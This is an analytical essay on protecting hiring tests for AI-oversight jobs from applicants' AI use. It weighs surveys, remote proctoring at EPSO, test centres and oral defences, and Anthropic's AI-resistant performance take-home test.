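Scherrer and colleagues ran their own experiment in spring 2025, when better models were available. They gave an online intelligence test to 226 people in Germany and recorded some of them by webcam. Recording made no significant difference to scores overall, and only 4% of the people on camera visibly cheated. But participants received the same payment whatever they scored. The experiment shows that people rarely cheat when they have nothing to gain, which is of little use to employers because applicants are competing for a job.

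### How many applicants use AI

Employers' impressions suggest that the problem is widespread. In the 2026 ISE survey, 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by applicants, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. The most common kinds were unauthorized AI use in interviews and in online assessments. According to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026), 47% of the employers reported that candidates had used AI to complete online assessments.

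These figures are shares of employers, and we can infer very little from them about the share of applicants who misbehave. *Early careers recruitment in 2025* (Isherwood, 2025) reports that the 155 employers in the 2025 survey handled over 1.8 million applications, or more than 11,000 each on average. If only one applicant in a thousand misbehaved, a typical employer would still have about a dozen cases and could truthfully report misconduct. Suspicion of cheating is also more common than evidence of it. Of the 382 HR and recruitment staff Clevry surveyed in the UK and the US, 62% believed that candidates were using AI to cheat, but only 26% had seen evidence of manipulated results.

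Surveys of applicants give lower figures for tests than for other parts of an application:

- Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,290 job candidates in late 2024. Of these, 39% had used AI while applying, and 29% of that group had used it for answers on an assessment. That comes to about 11% of all candidates.
- Isherwood cites a 2025 survey by the careers organization Prospects, in which one in ten students had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews.
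- In the 2026 Prospects survey of 5,000 students and graduates, 73% had used AI somewhere in the application process and 46% had used it to write a CV or cover letter, as Rea (2026), in *Students use AI to compete, yet oppose AI assessment*, reports.

SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* reports a much higher figure. Fabric, a company that sells AI-run interviews, found signs of cheating in 38.5% of candidates across nearly 20,000 interviews. However, these were interviews rather than tests, and signs of cheating can include innocent behaviour.

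The most careful study of test-takers' own reports is *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments* (Robie, Wingate and colleagues, 2026), which asked applicants about their AI use on a standard hiring assessment with both ability and non-ability sections. Of 5,675 applicants in the third quarter of 2024, fewer than 3% reported using generative AI, though up to 19% reported using it together with tools such as search engines. Reported use was higher among the 3,356 applicants in the same quarter of 2025. Psytech SA, a South African test distributor, says the study found that roughly one in three reported using it, which would be a steep rise.

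Robie and colleagues also compared AI use with applicants' scores for potential job fit and found no systematic link, except for a small negative association for people who used AI because of stress. This seems like good news for employers, since AI users weren't concentrated among the top scorers.

But self-reports are weak evidence. Applicants who have just cheated have a reason to deny it, so the true rate is probably higher than the reported one. People also mean different things by AI use. EHEA's *Academic Integrity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when one researcher asked students what they had done to "cheat" with AI, the answers ranged from online exams to proofreading and having a concept explained. Even an honest answer doesn't show how many points the help was worth. The job-fit score is a prediction made at the time of hiring, so it can't show how the person later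 performed. The lack of a link between reported AI use and job fit could also mean that AI raised weak applicants to the level of everyone else, which an employer would want to know.

The rates are likely to be higher among applicants for oversight jobs. *AI at Work* (Haig, 2026) reports that 70% of more than 45,000 job candidates had ever used generative AI, so about 30% had never used it. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) calls AI use among UK undergraduates "near universal". *Nearly all undergrads using AI on assignments* (Henrys) reports that 95% of the 1,054 students in that survey had used generative AI to help with assessed work. Jobs checking or evaluating AI will mostly attract graduates and people who already know the tools well. Most of them may still choose to take a test without AI, but few will do so because they don't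 know how to use a chatbot.

### Warnings, behavioural monitoring and face checks

The simplest deterrent is a warning of a sentence or two before the test starts. In 2024 Robie and colleagues compared three warnings with no warning. One described the consequences of using AI, one was educational, and one appealed to reasoning. All three reduced reported use, with limited evidence that the warning about consequences worked best. They tested only that one in 2025, and it worked again. But a warning may also make people less willing to admit using AI, and self-reports can't separate that from a real drop in use. Steger and colleagues, whose comparison didn't rely on admissions, found no significant effect of countermeasures, according to Scherrer and colleagues.

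Podium, which sells ability tests and the software that protects them, has evidence from observed behaviour. Its researchers Shaban, Rose and Reid argued in May 2026 that employers should look for signs of applicants seeking help instead of trying to detect AI-written answers. Podium's software gives each session a "Confidence Score" based on how often the applicant leaves the test window and how irregular the answer times are. From more than 106,000 real test sessions in six countries, the researchers estimate that about one in five unsupervised candidates shows signs of attempted cheating, but only about one in twenty gains a meaningful advantage. The others who attempt it ask for help badly, get a wrong answer or run out of time.

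In a study to check the score, 372 people in the UK took a test, half of them honestly and half with encouragement to use AI. Given one assisted and one honest session, the score would pick out the assisted one 82% of the time. People who were good with AI were no better at avoiding detection, since they still had to leave the test window.

Psytech SA, which distributes Podium's test, describes what seems to be the same experiment with 415 participants. It reports that the software cleared 93% of honest candidates and that 91% of the sessions it flagged were really assisted. The 91% would be lower in real hiring, because the experiment allowed so many participants, 293 of the 415, to use AI. If 200 of 1,000 real applicants seek help, the software will wrongly flag about 56 of the 800 honest ones. Even if it also caught all 200, more than a fifth of its flags would be false. The assisted participants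 also had no reason to hide their AI use, as real applicants would. The risk of false flags is a good reason for Podium's recommendation that a person review every flag.

In August 2025 Podium began telling candidates before each test that it monitored their sessions. The share of sessions flagged at its strictest threshold fell from 6.5% to 1.9%. Average scores barely changed, but this doesn't show, as Shaban and colleagues conclude, that the message changed behaviour without changing who got hired. If the 4.6% of candidates who stopped showing signs of cheating had each scored a full standard deviation lower, the average would have fallen by only about 0.05 standard deviations, within the range that Podium observed. A drop that small could still change a shortlist considerably. Some candidates may also have switched to kinds of help that the software can't detect.

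Podium acknowledges that software monitoring the test window misses any help that doesn't pass through it. For important decisions, the company therefore offers face checks, in which the camera takes occasional pictures to confirm that one person is present and working. When Podium compared 2,194 matched sessions in Australia, scores were 0.52 standard deviations lower on the verbal section and 0.63 lower on the numerical section with face checks than without them.

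Those differences are too large to be consistent with the headline estimate. If only one candidate in twenty gained from cheating, each would have to gain more than 12 standard deviations to raise the average by 0.63, which is impossible. Even if one in five gained, each would have to gain more than three. So either many more candidates get useful help than Podium estimates, or the groups differed in some other way. The second explanation is plausible because the sessions came from different client organizations, and matching candidates on demographic traits doesn't make them equally able.

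Psytech SA reports a similar comparison of 7,358 pairs of candidates, in which the camera lowered test scores but the Confidence Scores hardly differed. If the camera stopped cheating there, the software had missed that cheating, and an estimate based on the software would be too low. Shaban and colleagues found the largest effect among suspicious-looking sessions, so the software catches some cheating, but one in twenty still looks more like a lower bound than a best guess.

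The harm from inflated scores depends on how the employer uses the test. Podium's own range is 30 to 70 inflated scores per 1,000 candidates. In the earlier example, if that many average applicants had top scores, an employer hiring the top 5% would lose between half and all of the test's benefit. An employer that only removes the weaker half would keep about three quarters of the benefit even with 200 such applicants. Virginia Tech's verdict that unsupervised tests are worthless is therefore about right for an employer that picks its overseers straight from the top of the list, but too strong for one that uses the test as a rough first filter, provided that a later stage, such as a test centre, decides who is hired.

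### When AI help leaves validity intact

A more radical defence is that AI help may not harm a test at all. Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, treat AI as a form of coaching, like the books, courses and practice tests applicants have long used. They draw on research into how coaching affects scores to set out three scenarios for how AI use might affect average scores and validity, and argue that the results can be good as well as bad for both applicants and employers. An employer needs to know which scenario it faces before deciding whether to fight AI use.

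A little algebra shows how validity could hold, fall or rise. Suppose honest scores have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate with job performance at *r*. AI then adds a gain to each score. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the gains and *q* their correlation with job performance. If the gains are unrelated to the honest scores, then

new validity = (*r* + *s* × *q*) / √(1 + *s*²).

If *r* = 0.4 and AI gives everyone the same boost, *s* is zero and validity stays at 0.4, though all the scores are higher. If the gains vary with *s* = 0.75 but are unrelated to job performance, validity falls to 0.32. This could happen if some applicants obey a ban on AI and others ignore it. If the people who gain most are also the better workers, with the same *s* and *q* = 0.4, validity rises to 0.56 because the test now also measures a second useful skill. Redman suggests something like this in noting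 that employers often want people who can use AI well.

That favorable case might apply to overseers if applicants had to question the model and correct its mistakes to get a good score, since that resembles the job. It is much less likely when the model alone beats nearly everyone, because a person who copies its answers then does as well as one who checks them, and the gain depends mainly on who was willing to use AI. The comparison with coaching also fails here, because a coached applicant still has to take the test, whereas a model can take it for them.

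Replying to Lievens and Dunlop in *A Consideration of Immediate and Long‐Term Consequences of Generative AI Usage*, Mirowska accepts that AI use can have benefits, but argues that employers get them only if they decide how AI fits into their selection process and make sure they are still assessing the right qualities. Employers that simply let it happen risk "sabotaging" their predictions of job performance and, later, working relationships and the organization's general climate. The damage to relationships would be especially serious in oversight, where colleagues have to trust that whoever approved an output actually checked it.

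## The case for supervised tests without AI

If an employer cannot tell whether a test score reflects the applicant's ability or an AI's, it can watch applicants take the test. The argument for doing so has three premises: an overseer needs judgment of their own, a test measures that judgment only if the applicant does the work, and only observation can ensure this. An employer that accepts all three should ban AI from its tests and supervise them, at least at the stage that decides who gets the job.

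### How well the premises hold

The first premise matters most when the AI is wrong. An overseer who can judge an output only by asking a model will tend to miss the errors that model makes, and catching those errors is the purpose of the job. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and only as far as they differ. The AI Act also implies some independence, since under it the assigned person should be able to override the system. But an employer can't tell from the premise how much judgment is enough, and whether unaided skill predicts good oversight is a separate, empirical question.

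The second premise is too strong. If someone asks a friend about one question in twenty, their score still mostly reflects their own ability. But the premise becomes more accurate as the help gets better, and it is almost entirely true when applicants copy answers from a model that scores higher than nearly all of them.

The third premise is the weakest. An employer might instead use a test that models do badly on, if it can find one. Observation also covers only the test itself, and applicants can use AI beforehand. The EU's graduate competition, for example, includes a 40-minute essay based on documents that applicants receive in advance. They could ask a model to draft answers to the likely questions and then memorize them.

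Still, observation can be worthwhile even if it misses some cheating. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, observation that stopped 20 of the 30 AI users would raise the hires' expected performance from 0.39 to 0.69 standard deviations above the pool's mean, compared with 0.83 if nobody cheated.

### A rule with nobody watching

The cheapest option is to forbid AI and trust applicants to comply. The UK's Civil Service Fast Stream recruits and trains future senior civil servants. Its *Guidance on the use of Generative AI (Gen AI)* lets applicants use AI to research the civil service, practise and get feedback on their practice answers, but forbids it during the tests and assessments themselves. The Fast Stream may withdraw an application if it suspects the applicant broke this rule.

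Ireland's public recruitment service, publicjobs, also bans AI in tests and interviews, but its rules for the rest of the process vary by competition. Some competitions allow AI on application forms if the contents are true, and some allow it for research tasks. Each competition's information booklet explains what is permitted and contains an honesty agreement, which applicants accept by applying. If they break it, publicjobs may remove them.

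AI companies have similar rules. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) encourages applicants to use the company's model, Claude, to polish their CVs and prepare for interviews, but they must complete take-home assessments and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic tells them otherwise.

Such rules take almost no effort to introduce and have some value. Honest applicants learn what the employer considers cheating, and an employer that catches someone can point to a rule that person knew about. The warnings discussed earlier also reduced the AI use that applicants reported.

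Banning AI doesn't help an employer detect its use. In the Dutch cover-letter experiment, recruiters who tried to pick out the AI-assisted letters did no better than chance, so an employer that acts on suspicion may reject honest applicants and miss those who used AI. An unenforced ban also favors people who ignore it, which is a particular problem in hiring overseers, who have to follow procedures when nobody is checking.

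### Remote observation

The next step up is to observe applicants at home through their own computers. The European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which selects staff for the EU institutions, does this. According to its *Instructions for online testing (TAO)* (2026), applicants install a browser extension called Proctorio, show an identity document to the camera and film their surroundings for 20 to 60 seconds. They turn the camera through a full circle and then sweep it over the desk, under it, around the chair and behind the screen.

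During the test, applicants must be alone, stay seated and keep their face visible, and they may not read questions aloud. They may not have pens, paper, headphones or a second screen. The desk may hold little more than the computer, an identity document, an unlabelled drink and two plain white tissues. Proctorio records audio, video and the screen, and analyses the recordings for suspicious behaviour. It ends the test automatically in some cases, such as when the applicant opens the task manager or loses the connection for more than two minutes. EPSO reviews the data before deciding whether anyone broke the rules.

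The instructions don't mention AI tools, but they block the easiest ways of using them. The software or the camera would probably detect an applicant who opened a chatbot in another tab or picked up a phone. A hidden device or a helper outside the camera's view is harder to rule out, and the tests leave time to use one. The verbal reasoning test in EPSO's graduate competition allows 35 minutes for 20 questions, and a current model can answer such a question in seconds.

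*Influence of Proctored Remote Versus Onsite Assessment on Candidate Scores, Assessment Types* (Campion, Campion and Strah, 2025) compared the results of 902 people whom an organization assessed remotely with those of 891 whom it assessed on site. Both groups applied for a wide range of professional jobs at about the same time and took the same cognitive ability tests, written case exercises and structured interviews. Test administrators watched the remote group live through the candidates' computer cameras.

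After allowing for the job, Campion and colleagues found that remote applicants scored no differently on the ability tests or the case exercises. They had predicted lower remote scores on the ability tests, because people at home face more distractions and have to avoid looking as though they are cheating. Remote applicants did better in the interviews, which raised their total scores slightly and the overall pass rate by 5%.

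The effects on different groups were small and mixed. Hispanic or Latino applicants did better on the ability test remotely than on site, as did Asian applicants on the case exercise and every group in the interview. The gaps between ethnic groups did not change, but women did better relative to men on the remote ability test than on the on-site one. Applicants considered the two settings equally fair.

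This is good evidence that remote observation doesn't put applicants off or disadvantage minority applicants. It is weaker evidence of security, because if cheating raised some scores and distraction lowered others, the averages could still match. A few successful cheats would also barely move the average, as in the comparison of scores before and after ChatGPT. The journal received the paper in July 2024, before reasoning models existed, and the study did not follow applicants into the job.

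Remote observation probably prevents much of the cheating that happens when nobody watches. Campion and colleagues note that the gap in the meta-analysis by Steger and colleagues widened to 0.27 standard deviations in high-stakes settings, and Podium's face checks coincided with even larger drops in scores. But this study used live observation, which is more expensive than having software flag recordings, and the result may not carry over to the cheaper method.

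### What happened at EPSO

EPSO is an important case because the people it selects go on to make and enforce EU rules, now including those on AI. The February notice for its 2026 graduate competition lists typical duties such as analysing policy, drafting legal acts and helping to enforce EU law (EPSO, 2026). EPSO has also had years of trouble with remote testing.

EPSO ran its tests in test centres until the COVID-19 pandemic, when it began moving them online. *EPSO*, an account by the staff union Renouveau & Démocratie, dates the crisis to 2022, when EPSO organized a fully remote competition without, in the union's view, preparing properly. In January 2023 EPSO's management board, on which the EU institutions sit, decided to hold all open competitions online.

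Many of the complaints that followed were about ordinary technical faults. Renouveau & Démocratie (2023) collected reports that the calculator and notepad completely covered the questions on small laptop screens. Some observers enforced the rules differently from others, and some distracted applicants by opening empty chat windows. In testimonies gathered by the Central Staff Committee (2023), one applicant with pregnancy-related complications said EPSO had scheduled a test that clashed with a medical appointment and replied too late to move it.

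Euronews (2026) reports that EPSO also had to cancel a major competition in 2023 and run it again from scratch. Republic World's *Botched EU Entrance Exam Sparks Backlash* describes a fault in an online test for translators, which 9,663 people took, that let applicants select several answers to questions that should have allowed only one.

EPP Group's *MEP Peter Agius appointed rapporteur on European Personnel Selection Office reform* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Agius, who was leading the European Parliament's work on reforming the office (EPSO), called for in-person tests to replace online ones that were prone to technical errors. In the milder resolution it adopted on 27 November, *Organisational mismanagement of the European personnel selection office (EPSO) competitions* (2025), the European Parliament urged EPSO to bring back certified test sites alongside remote testing and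 let applicants choose between them. Parliament noted that tests in EPSO's centres had had fewer technical problems. It also cited the EU's data protection supervisor, who had recommended in April 2023 that EPSO pause remote testing because EPSO had never measured how well it worked compared with on-site testing.

The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on organisational mismanagement* defended remote testing as greener, more flexible and more efficient, and as easier for carers, people with limited mobility and people in remote areas. It did not promise to reopen the test centres, though on-site tests remain available to applicants with disabilities who need special arrangements. The main remedy it offered was a new test provider, hired in June 2025 under a contract with stricter supervision.

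The 2026 graduate competition, the first of its kind since 2019, drew 174,727 applicants (corrected from 174,922), compared with just over 22,000 in 2019 (EPSO, 2026). They were competing for 1,490 places on a reserve list from which the institutions can recruit. In March, András Baneth, who writes for a company that prepares applicants for EPSO tests, wrote in *EPSO's AD5 Dilemma* (Baneth, 2026) that EPSO had expected about 50,000 applicants and that the original tender limited the provider's capacity to 15,000 per round of testing. He expected more than 120,000 people to take the tests, even after no-shows.

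EPSO responded by splitting the competition. Everyone with a valid application first takes the reasoning tests, and those who pass take the remaining tests in 2027. The reasoning tests began on 9 November 2026, according to Euronews' *EPSO* (2026). The round had proved "completely unmanageable", and Vinocur (2026), in *The EU weighs axing its exam board*, had reported in September that the Commission was considering major changes to EPSO amid accusations that it was no longer fit for purpose.

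This dispute does not involve applicants' use of AI. Parliament's resolution mentions AI only as something EPSO itself might rely on too heavily, and the Commission replied that EPSO uses it only to help with invigilation. The competition notice and EPSO's *Behaviour leading to possible disqualification* (2025) both list cheating as a ground for disqualification without naming AI. Parliament asked for test centres because remote tests kept failing, so the episode shows the problems remote observation can cause at this scale but gives no evidence about how many people cheat.

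The competition would still be very vulnerable to cheating. Suppose 120,000 people take the tests and 1% of them use enough AI help, undetected by the camera, to reach the top of the ranking. They would take 1,200 of the 1,490 places. This is a bad case rather than a likely one, because they would have to cheat successfully in several tests, but even a much lower rate would affect hundreds of posts. The scoring rules limit some of the damage. Numerical and abstract reasoning are pass-or-fail, so applicants who could pass them unaided gain nothing by cheating. However, verbal reasoning makes up 35% of the final score under the original notice.

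### Test centres, and whom to send there

At a test centre, the employer controls the room, the computer and the network, and staff can check identities in person. Candidates can still use hidden devices, but at much greater risk. Everyone also uses the same equipment, which would have prevented many of the complaints about EPSO's remote tests.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a large UK-based body that examines accountants around the world, announced in December 2025 that it would end remote exams from March 2026 except in special circumstances. It cited cheating, including with AI. ACCA had supervised its remote exams, but decided that this wasn't secure enough. The decision doesn't show how common cheating was, though, and a body that certifies accountants may accept higher costs than an employer filling a few posts.

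Those costs include rooms, staff and equipment for the employer, and travel and perhaps a day's pay for applicants. They would be enormous if 120,000 people had to attend, but the employer needs secure scores only from people who might actually get the job. In the example with 1,000 applicants, suppose the employer invites the 200 highest scorers on the unsupervised test to a centre and ranks them on a second version of it. All 30 AI users reach the second test but lose their advantage there. The 200 also include everyone whose honest score belongs in the top 50, so the hires' expected performance returns to about 0.83, and the employer pays for 200 seats instead of 1,000. Real scores vary between sittings, so in practice performance would recover less fully.

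The shortlist has to be long enough to include as many honest applicants as the employer needs, even if some of the people on it cheated. EPSO plans to mark the essays of roughly 2,235 people, one and a half times the number of places. If it sent only that many to a test centre and 1,200 of them had cheated to get there, 1,035 honest applicants would be left for 1,490 places. A shortlist of about 2,700 would leave about 1,500, and only about 2% of the 120,000 applicants would have to travel.

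### Interviews and oral defence

A live interview, unlike a fixed test, lets the employer change the questions along the way. In an oral defence, the applicant first writes something, such as a memo advising a hospital on whether to adopt an AI tool. Two assessors read it and mark the points where the applicant had to make a choice. They then ask why the applicant rejected the alternative, what evidence would change their mind, or what they would recommend if the tool's error rate were twice as high. The assessors score the answers against a guide they wrote beforehand, so that a confident manner counts for less.

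An oral defence doesn't prove that the applicant wrote the memo. An applicant could study a memo written by a model and defend it well. That may not matter much for an overseer, because a large part of the job is understanding text they didn't write and knowing where it is weak. The defence still exposes applicants who don't understand what they submitted. An employer that also needs to know whether applicants can write should have them write the memo at a test centre.

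The conversation should take place in person. Over video, an applicant can read a model's answers off the screen, and the ISE survey suggests that some do. Campion and colleagues found that applicants scored higher in remote interviews, perhaps for an innocent reason such as feeling more relaxed at home, but their study can't rule out help that interviewers couldn't see.

The main drawback of oral defences is the time they take. If two assessors spend half an hour with each applicant, 2,235 defences take 2,235 working hours, or well over a year of one person's time, not counting the time needed to read the memos. For 120,000 applicants, they would take one person 75 years. Oral exams are also harder to standardize. Assessors differ in how hard they press, and people who are nervous or speaking a second language may understand more than they manage to say. Standardizing would be even harder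 for EPSO because it tests in 24 languages, and Parliament has already criticized it for uneven quality between them. An oral defence therefore works best as a last stage for a small number of people, with the same opening questions for everyone and assessors who score separately before they compare notes.

### Access, privacy and realism

Travelling to a test centre is hardest for some of the people an employer may most want to reach. It can exclude carers and people who live far from a city, and paying for the journey solves only part of the problem. But remote observation also excludes people. EPSO requires applicants to have a quiet room of their own and full administrator rights on their computer. EPSO (2026) told a staff union in June that staff could not use their work laptops in the graduate competition. Applicants who have to stand up because of pain, or who read aloud to concentrate,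 break the rules unless EPSO has approved an exception. Baneth points out that such exceptions add up quickly. If 1% of the graduate applicants needed one, EPSO would face more than 1,700 individual decisions.

Parliament lets every applicant choose the setting, which is good for access but weak on security, because people who intend to cheat will choose the one where it is easier. ACCA's approach seems better for a test that decides who gets hired. It uses a centre by default and allows remote observation for people who can show that they need it. EPSO does the opposite, offering the centre as the exception. An employer that keeps a remote option can protect honest applicants by following the remote test with an in-person oral defence for anyone it is about to hire.

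The privacy objection applies much more to remote observation than to supervision in general, because an invigilator in a hall sees far less of a candidate's private life. EPSO records the inside of candidates' homes and advises them to remove anything that might reveal their religion or politics before they film the room. It also has them turn off their firewall and antivirus software. EPSO says it collects no biometric data, but Parliament wanted an independent review of its remote testing, including its reliance on contractors whose servers are outside the EU.

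Another objection is that a test without AI is unrealistic, since overseers will have AI at work. EPSO's digital skills test, for example, asks 40 multiple-choice questions about using digital technology, but applicants may not open another browser tab. Such a test may give low scores to people who would do the job well with good tools, and high scores to people who would trust a model too much.

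The usual reply is that an employer can test the two skills separately. Anthropic says it wants people who are excellent at working with AI, but its take-home tasks exclude AI by default. An unaided test shows what an applicant can contribute when the model is wrong, and the employer can assess how they use the tools at another stage or teach them after hiring. This reply is convincing for a radiologist who should form a view of a scan before seeing the AI's report, but less so for someone who will evaluate new models, who may direct AI tools all day and rarely reason through a problem alone. For that job, a supervised test without AI can screen out people who lack the basic ability, but ranking the remaining applicants by small differences in unaided scores could favour the wrong ones.

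## The case for tests that AI cannot pass

An employer can give applicants a task that AI does badly instead of watching them take the test. A test is AI-resistant if current models do worse on it than good applicants. People can take such a test at home, and the employer needn't find out who used a chatbot, because a chatbot's answers alone won't get anyone hired. But such tasks are hard to find, and the employer has to find another when a new model solves the current one.

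The best-documented attempt comes from Anthropic. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026) recounts how Tristan Hume, a lead on the company's performance optimization team, wrote a take-home test and has since rewritten it twice. The applicants were performance engineers, who make programs run faster on AI chips. They are not overseers in the narrow sense, but the case shows how a good test stopped working.

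### The original test

In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train a new model and had too few performance engineers for all the hardware it was buying. Hume asked for applicants on Twitter, got more promising ones than the company could interview, and so spent two weeks designing a test to sort them.

Applicants work on an imaginary chip that Hume simulated in software and modelled on Google's AI chips. Several of its units run instructions in the same clock cycle, a single instruction can operate on many numbers, and the programmer has to manage the fast local memory by hand. Applicants receive a slow program that follows paths through a tree of numbers and rewrite it to finish in fewer cycles. Their score is the number of cycles the new program takes.

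A programmer's analysis from February 2026, *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, compares the task to packing boxes into a grid. Each row is one cycle and has about ten cells, each box is an operation, and most boxes fit only one kind of cell. The aim is to use as few rows as possible, which is hard because one kind of cell fills up while others stay empty.

Hume wanted the test to resemble the job and to reward good fundamentals over specialist knowledge. It also shouldn't depend on a single insight, and it should contain more work than even a strong applicant could finish. Applicants had four hours, which gave them time to understand unfamiliar code and build debugging tools. That is hard to fit into a 50-minute interview. Hume also let them use AI, an exception to Anthropic's usual rule for take-home tasks. Long problems are harder for models to solve completely, so applicants could use the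 tools they would have at work and still show their own ability.

Over 1,000 people have taken the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Hume says it "proved predictive". The highest scorer in the first batch soon worked around a software bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with little on their CVs. These examples are encouraging, but they include only people Anthropic hired, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Hume also gives no correlation between scores and performance.

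### How Claude caught up

By May 2025 more than half of the applicants would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every applicant's four-hour result.

The fix was fairly simple because the problem contained more work than anyone could finish in four hours. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the start of version 2. Hume also added features to the chip and removed a part of the task that Claude had already solved. The new time limit was two hours, mainly because applicants took weeks to find a free half-day. Anthropic (2026) reports that this version's starting code runs in 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the slowest version of the program.

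Version 2 lasted several months. Then an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour and stopped, having concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory could not deliver data any faster. After Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a way around this apparent limit. Its score after two hours matched the best human result in that time, which came from someone who had relied heavily on Claude. Further trials confirmed that the model could beat people in two hours.

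*Anthropics Compiler Challenge* calculates where such a barrier lies. The task includes 512 memory lookups that need eight loads each, and the chip can do two loads per cycle. The lookups therefore take 2,048 cycles, unless the programmer loads the possible values in advance and replaces many of the lookups with a series of simple choices between those values. Opus 4 got stuck at 2,164 cycles even after many hours. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, dmytro reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 2,160 in about half an hour, at a cost of $3, and then barely improved in two more hours. Both scores are just above 2,048, so these models probably never found the alternative to the lookups. It also seems that good scores on version 2 depended more heavily on a single insight than Hume had intended, and that an applicant who merely knew a better score was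 possible could have given Claude the decisive hint.

A selective employer may see no harm from several generations of models and then lose nearly all of a test's value to the next one, which may be why the test survived Opus 4 but not Opus 4.5. Suppose every applicant can hand the task to a model, so that nobody scores below the model, while people who would beat it keep their own scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 50 posts and a predictive validity of 0.4, the hires average 0.83 standard deviations above the pool in job performance. A model at the 95th percentile of applicants changes nothing, because the best 50 still score above it. If the model reaches the 97.5th percentile, only 25 people score above it. The employer has to fill the other 25 posts at random from everyone who is tied, and the average falls to 0.46. The average is 0.20 when the model reaches the 99th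 percentile, and zero when it beats everybody.

### Cycle counts and time limits

When Anthropic retired the test, it published a version as an open challenge with no time limit. It invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Claude Opus 4.5's best result at launch, to send in their code and a CV. The investment firm Paradigm now hosts a leaderboard for the challenge, and Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists runs by newer models, including the Chinese model GLM 5.2.

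| Model | Conditions | Cycles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours, special test setup | 1,579 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours, special test setup | 1,487 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours, improved setup | 1,363 | Hume |
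| GLM 5.2 | Three hours, one attempt | 1,990 | Paradigm |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours, repeated attempts | 1,404 | Paradigm |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Three hours, one attempt | 1,378 | Paradigm |
| Claude Fable 5 | Four hours, one attempt | 999 | Paradigm |

Short time limits favour models. People typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, while Claude started work almost immediately. Extra time helped the model less, with an increase from two hours to 11.5 improving Opus 4.5's score by only 6%. In January the fastest human solution ever submitted was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced, though Anthropic won't reveal the number. sambhavg (2026), in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*, also beat Opus 4.5 in February, reaching 1,218 cycles.

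A longer test would therefore have stayed useful to Anthropic for longer, though probably not much longer, if enough applicants had been willing to give up several days. Fable 5 needed 27% fewer cycles than Opus 4.5's best run, and took four hours, the length of the original test. Paradigm warns that these are single runs that others may not reproduce. The model may also have learned from solutions posted online, since *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* had outlined how to get below 1,000 cycles in February. Even so, anyone who can run Fable 5 for an afternoon can now beat the threshold by a third.

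Such a score is weak evidence about the person who submits it. matthewtejo's *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* describes a participant whose hand-written attempts at a key technique, running different stages of the work side by side, got down to 2,700 cycles. The version this participant guided Claude to write reached the 1500s. By the standards of the two-hour test, 2,700 cycles is mediocre, while a result in the 1500s would have beaten every human.

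### The options Hume rejected

Some colleagues suggested banning applicants from using AI. Hume expected a ban to be hard to enforce, and also disliked the idea itself. People at Anthropic were still doing vital work alongside Claude, so Hume thought applicants should be able to stand out while using it too.

Others wanted to pass only applicants who did substantially better than Claude alone, an early form of scoring what a person adds to AI. Hume worried that Claude would work so fast that a person trying to direct it would always be catching up with what it had just done, and that the best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

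A third possibility was to test what performance engineers now spend their time on, which is tough debugging, designing systems, working out how to verify that systems are correct, and simplifying code that Claude has written. Hume found these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. This is a problem for anyone hiring overseers, because Hume could not fit the parts of the job that look most like oversight into a two-hour test.

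### Two redesigns

Hume still wanted a realistic problem and picked one of the trickier optimizations from real work at Anthropic, which involved rearranging a table of data without causing bottlenecks in the chip's memory. Claude Opus 4.5 found a solution Hume hadn't thought of, which was to rearrange the whole computation instead of the data. Hume changed the problem to rule this out, and Claude then failed to find the most efficient answer. The new test seemed ready, but when Hume checked it by giving Claude more time to think, Claude solved the problem.

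Hume later thought this was the wrong problem to choose, because engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with it and written about it, so Claude had plenty of training data to draw on. Something similar had already happened with an interview question Hume wrote in 2023. The question was meant to depend on problem-solving more than knowledge, but it came from a real, if obscure, problem at work. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. The team still uses the question because its other interview questions are no more resistant to AI.

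Hume based the next test on programming games by the studio Zachtronics. In one of them, *Shenzhen I/O*, the player splits a program across several tiny chips, each of which can hold only about ten instructions and one or two values. Good solutions use strange tricks, such as storing information in the program's current position. Hume wrote a set of puzzles with a similarly restricted instruction set and scored applicants on how few instructions they used. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle. Hume then wrote more, and colleagues confirmed that people less familiar with the puzzles than Hume could still beat Claude.

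The games show the player what the program is doing, but Hume's test only checks whether a solution is valid. Applicants have to decide whether to build a debugging tool, perhaps by asking a model to write one, or rely on printed messages. Hume counts that decision as part of what the test measures.

### What unfamiliarity buys, and what it costs

The puzzles are based on the idea that a model's advantage comes largely from training on far more problems than any applicant has seen, so it does best on problems that resemble those in its training data. On an unfamiliar kind of problem, it has to reason from the rules, which a good engineer can also do.

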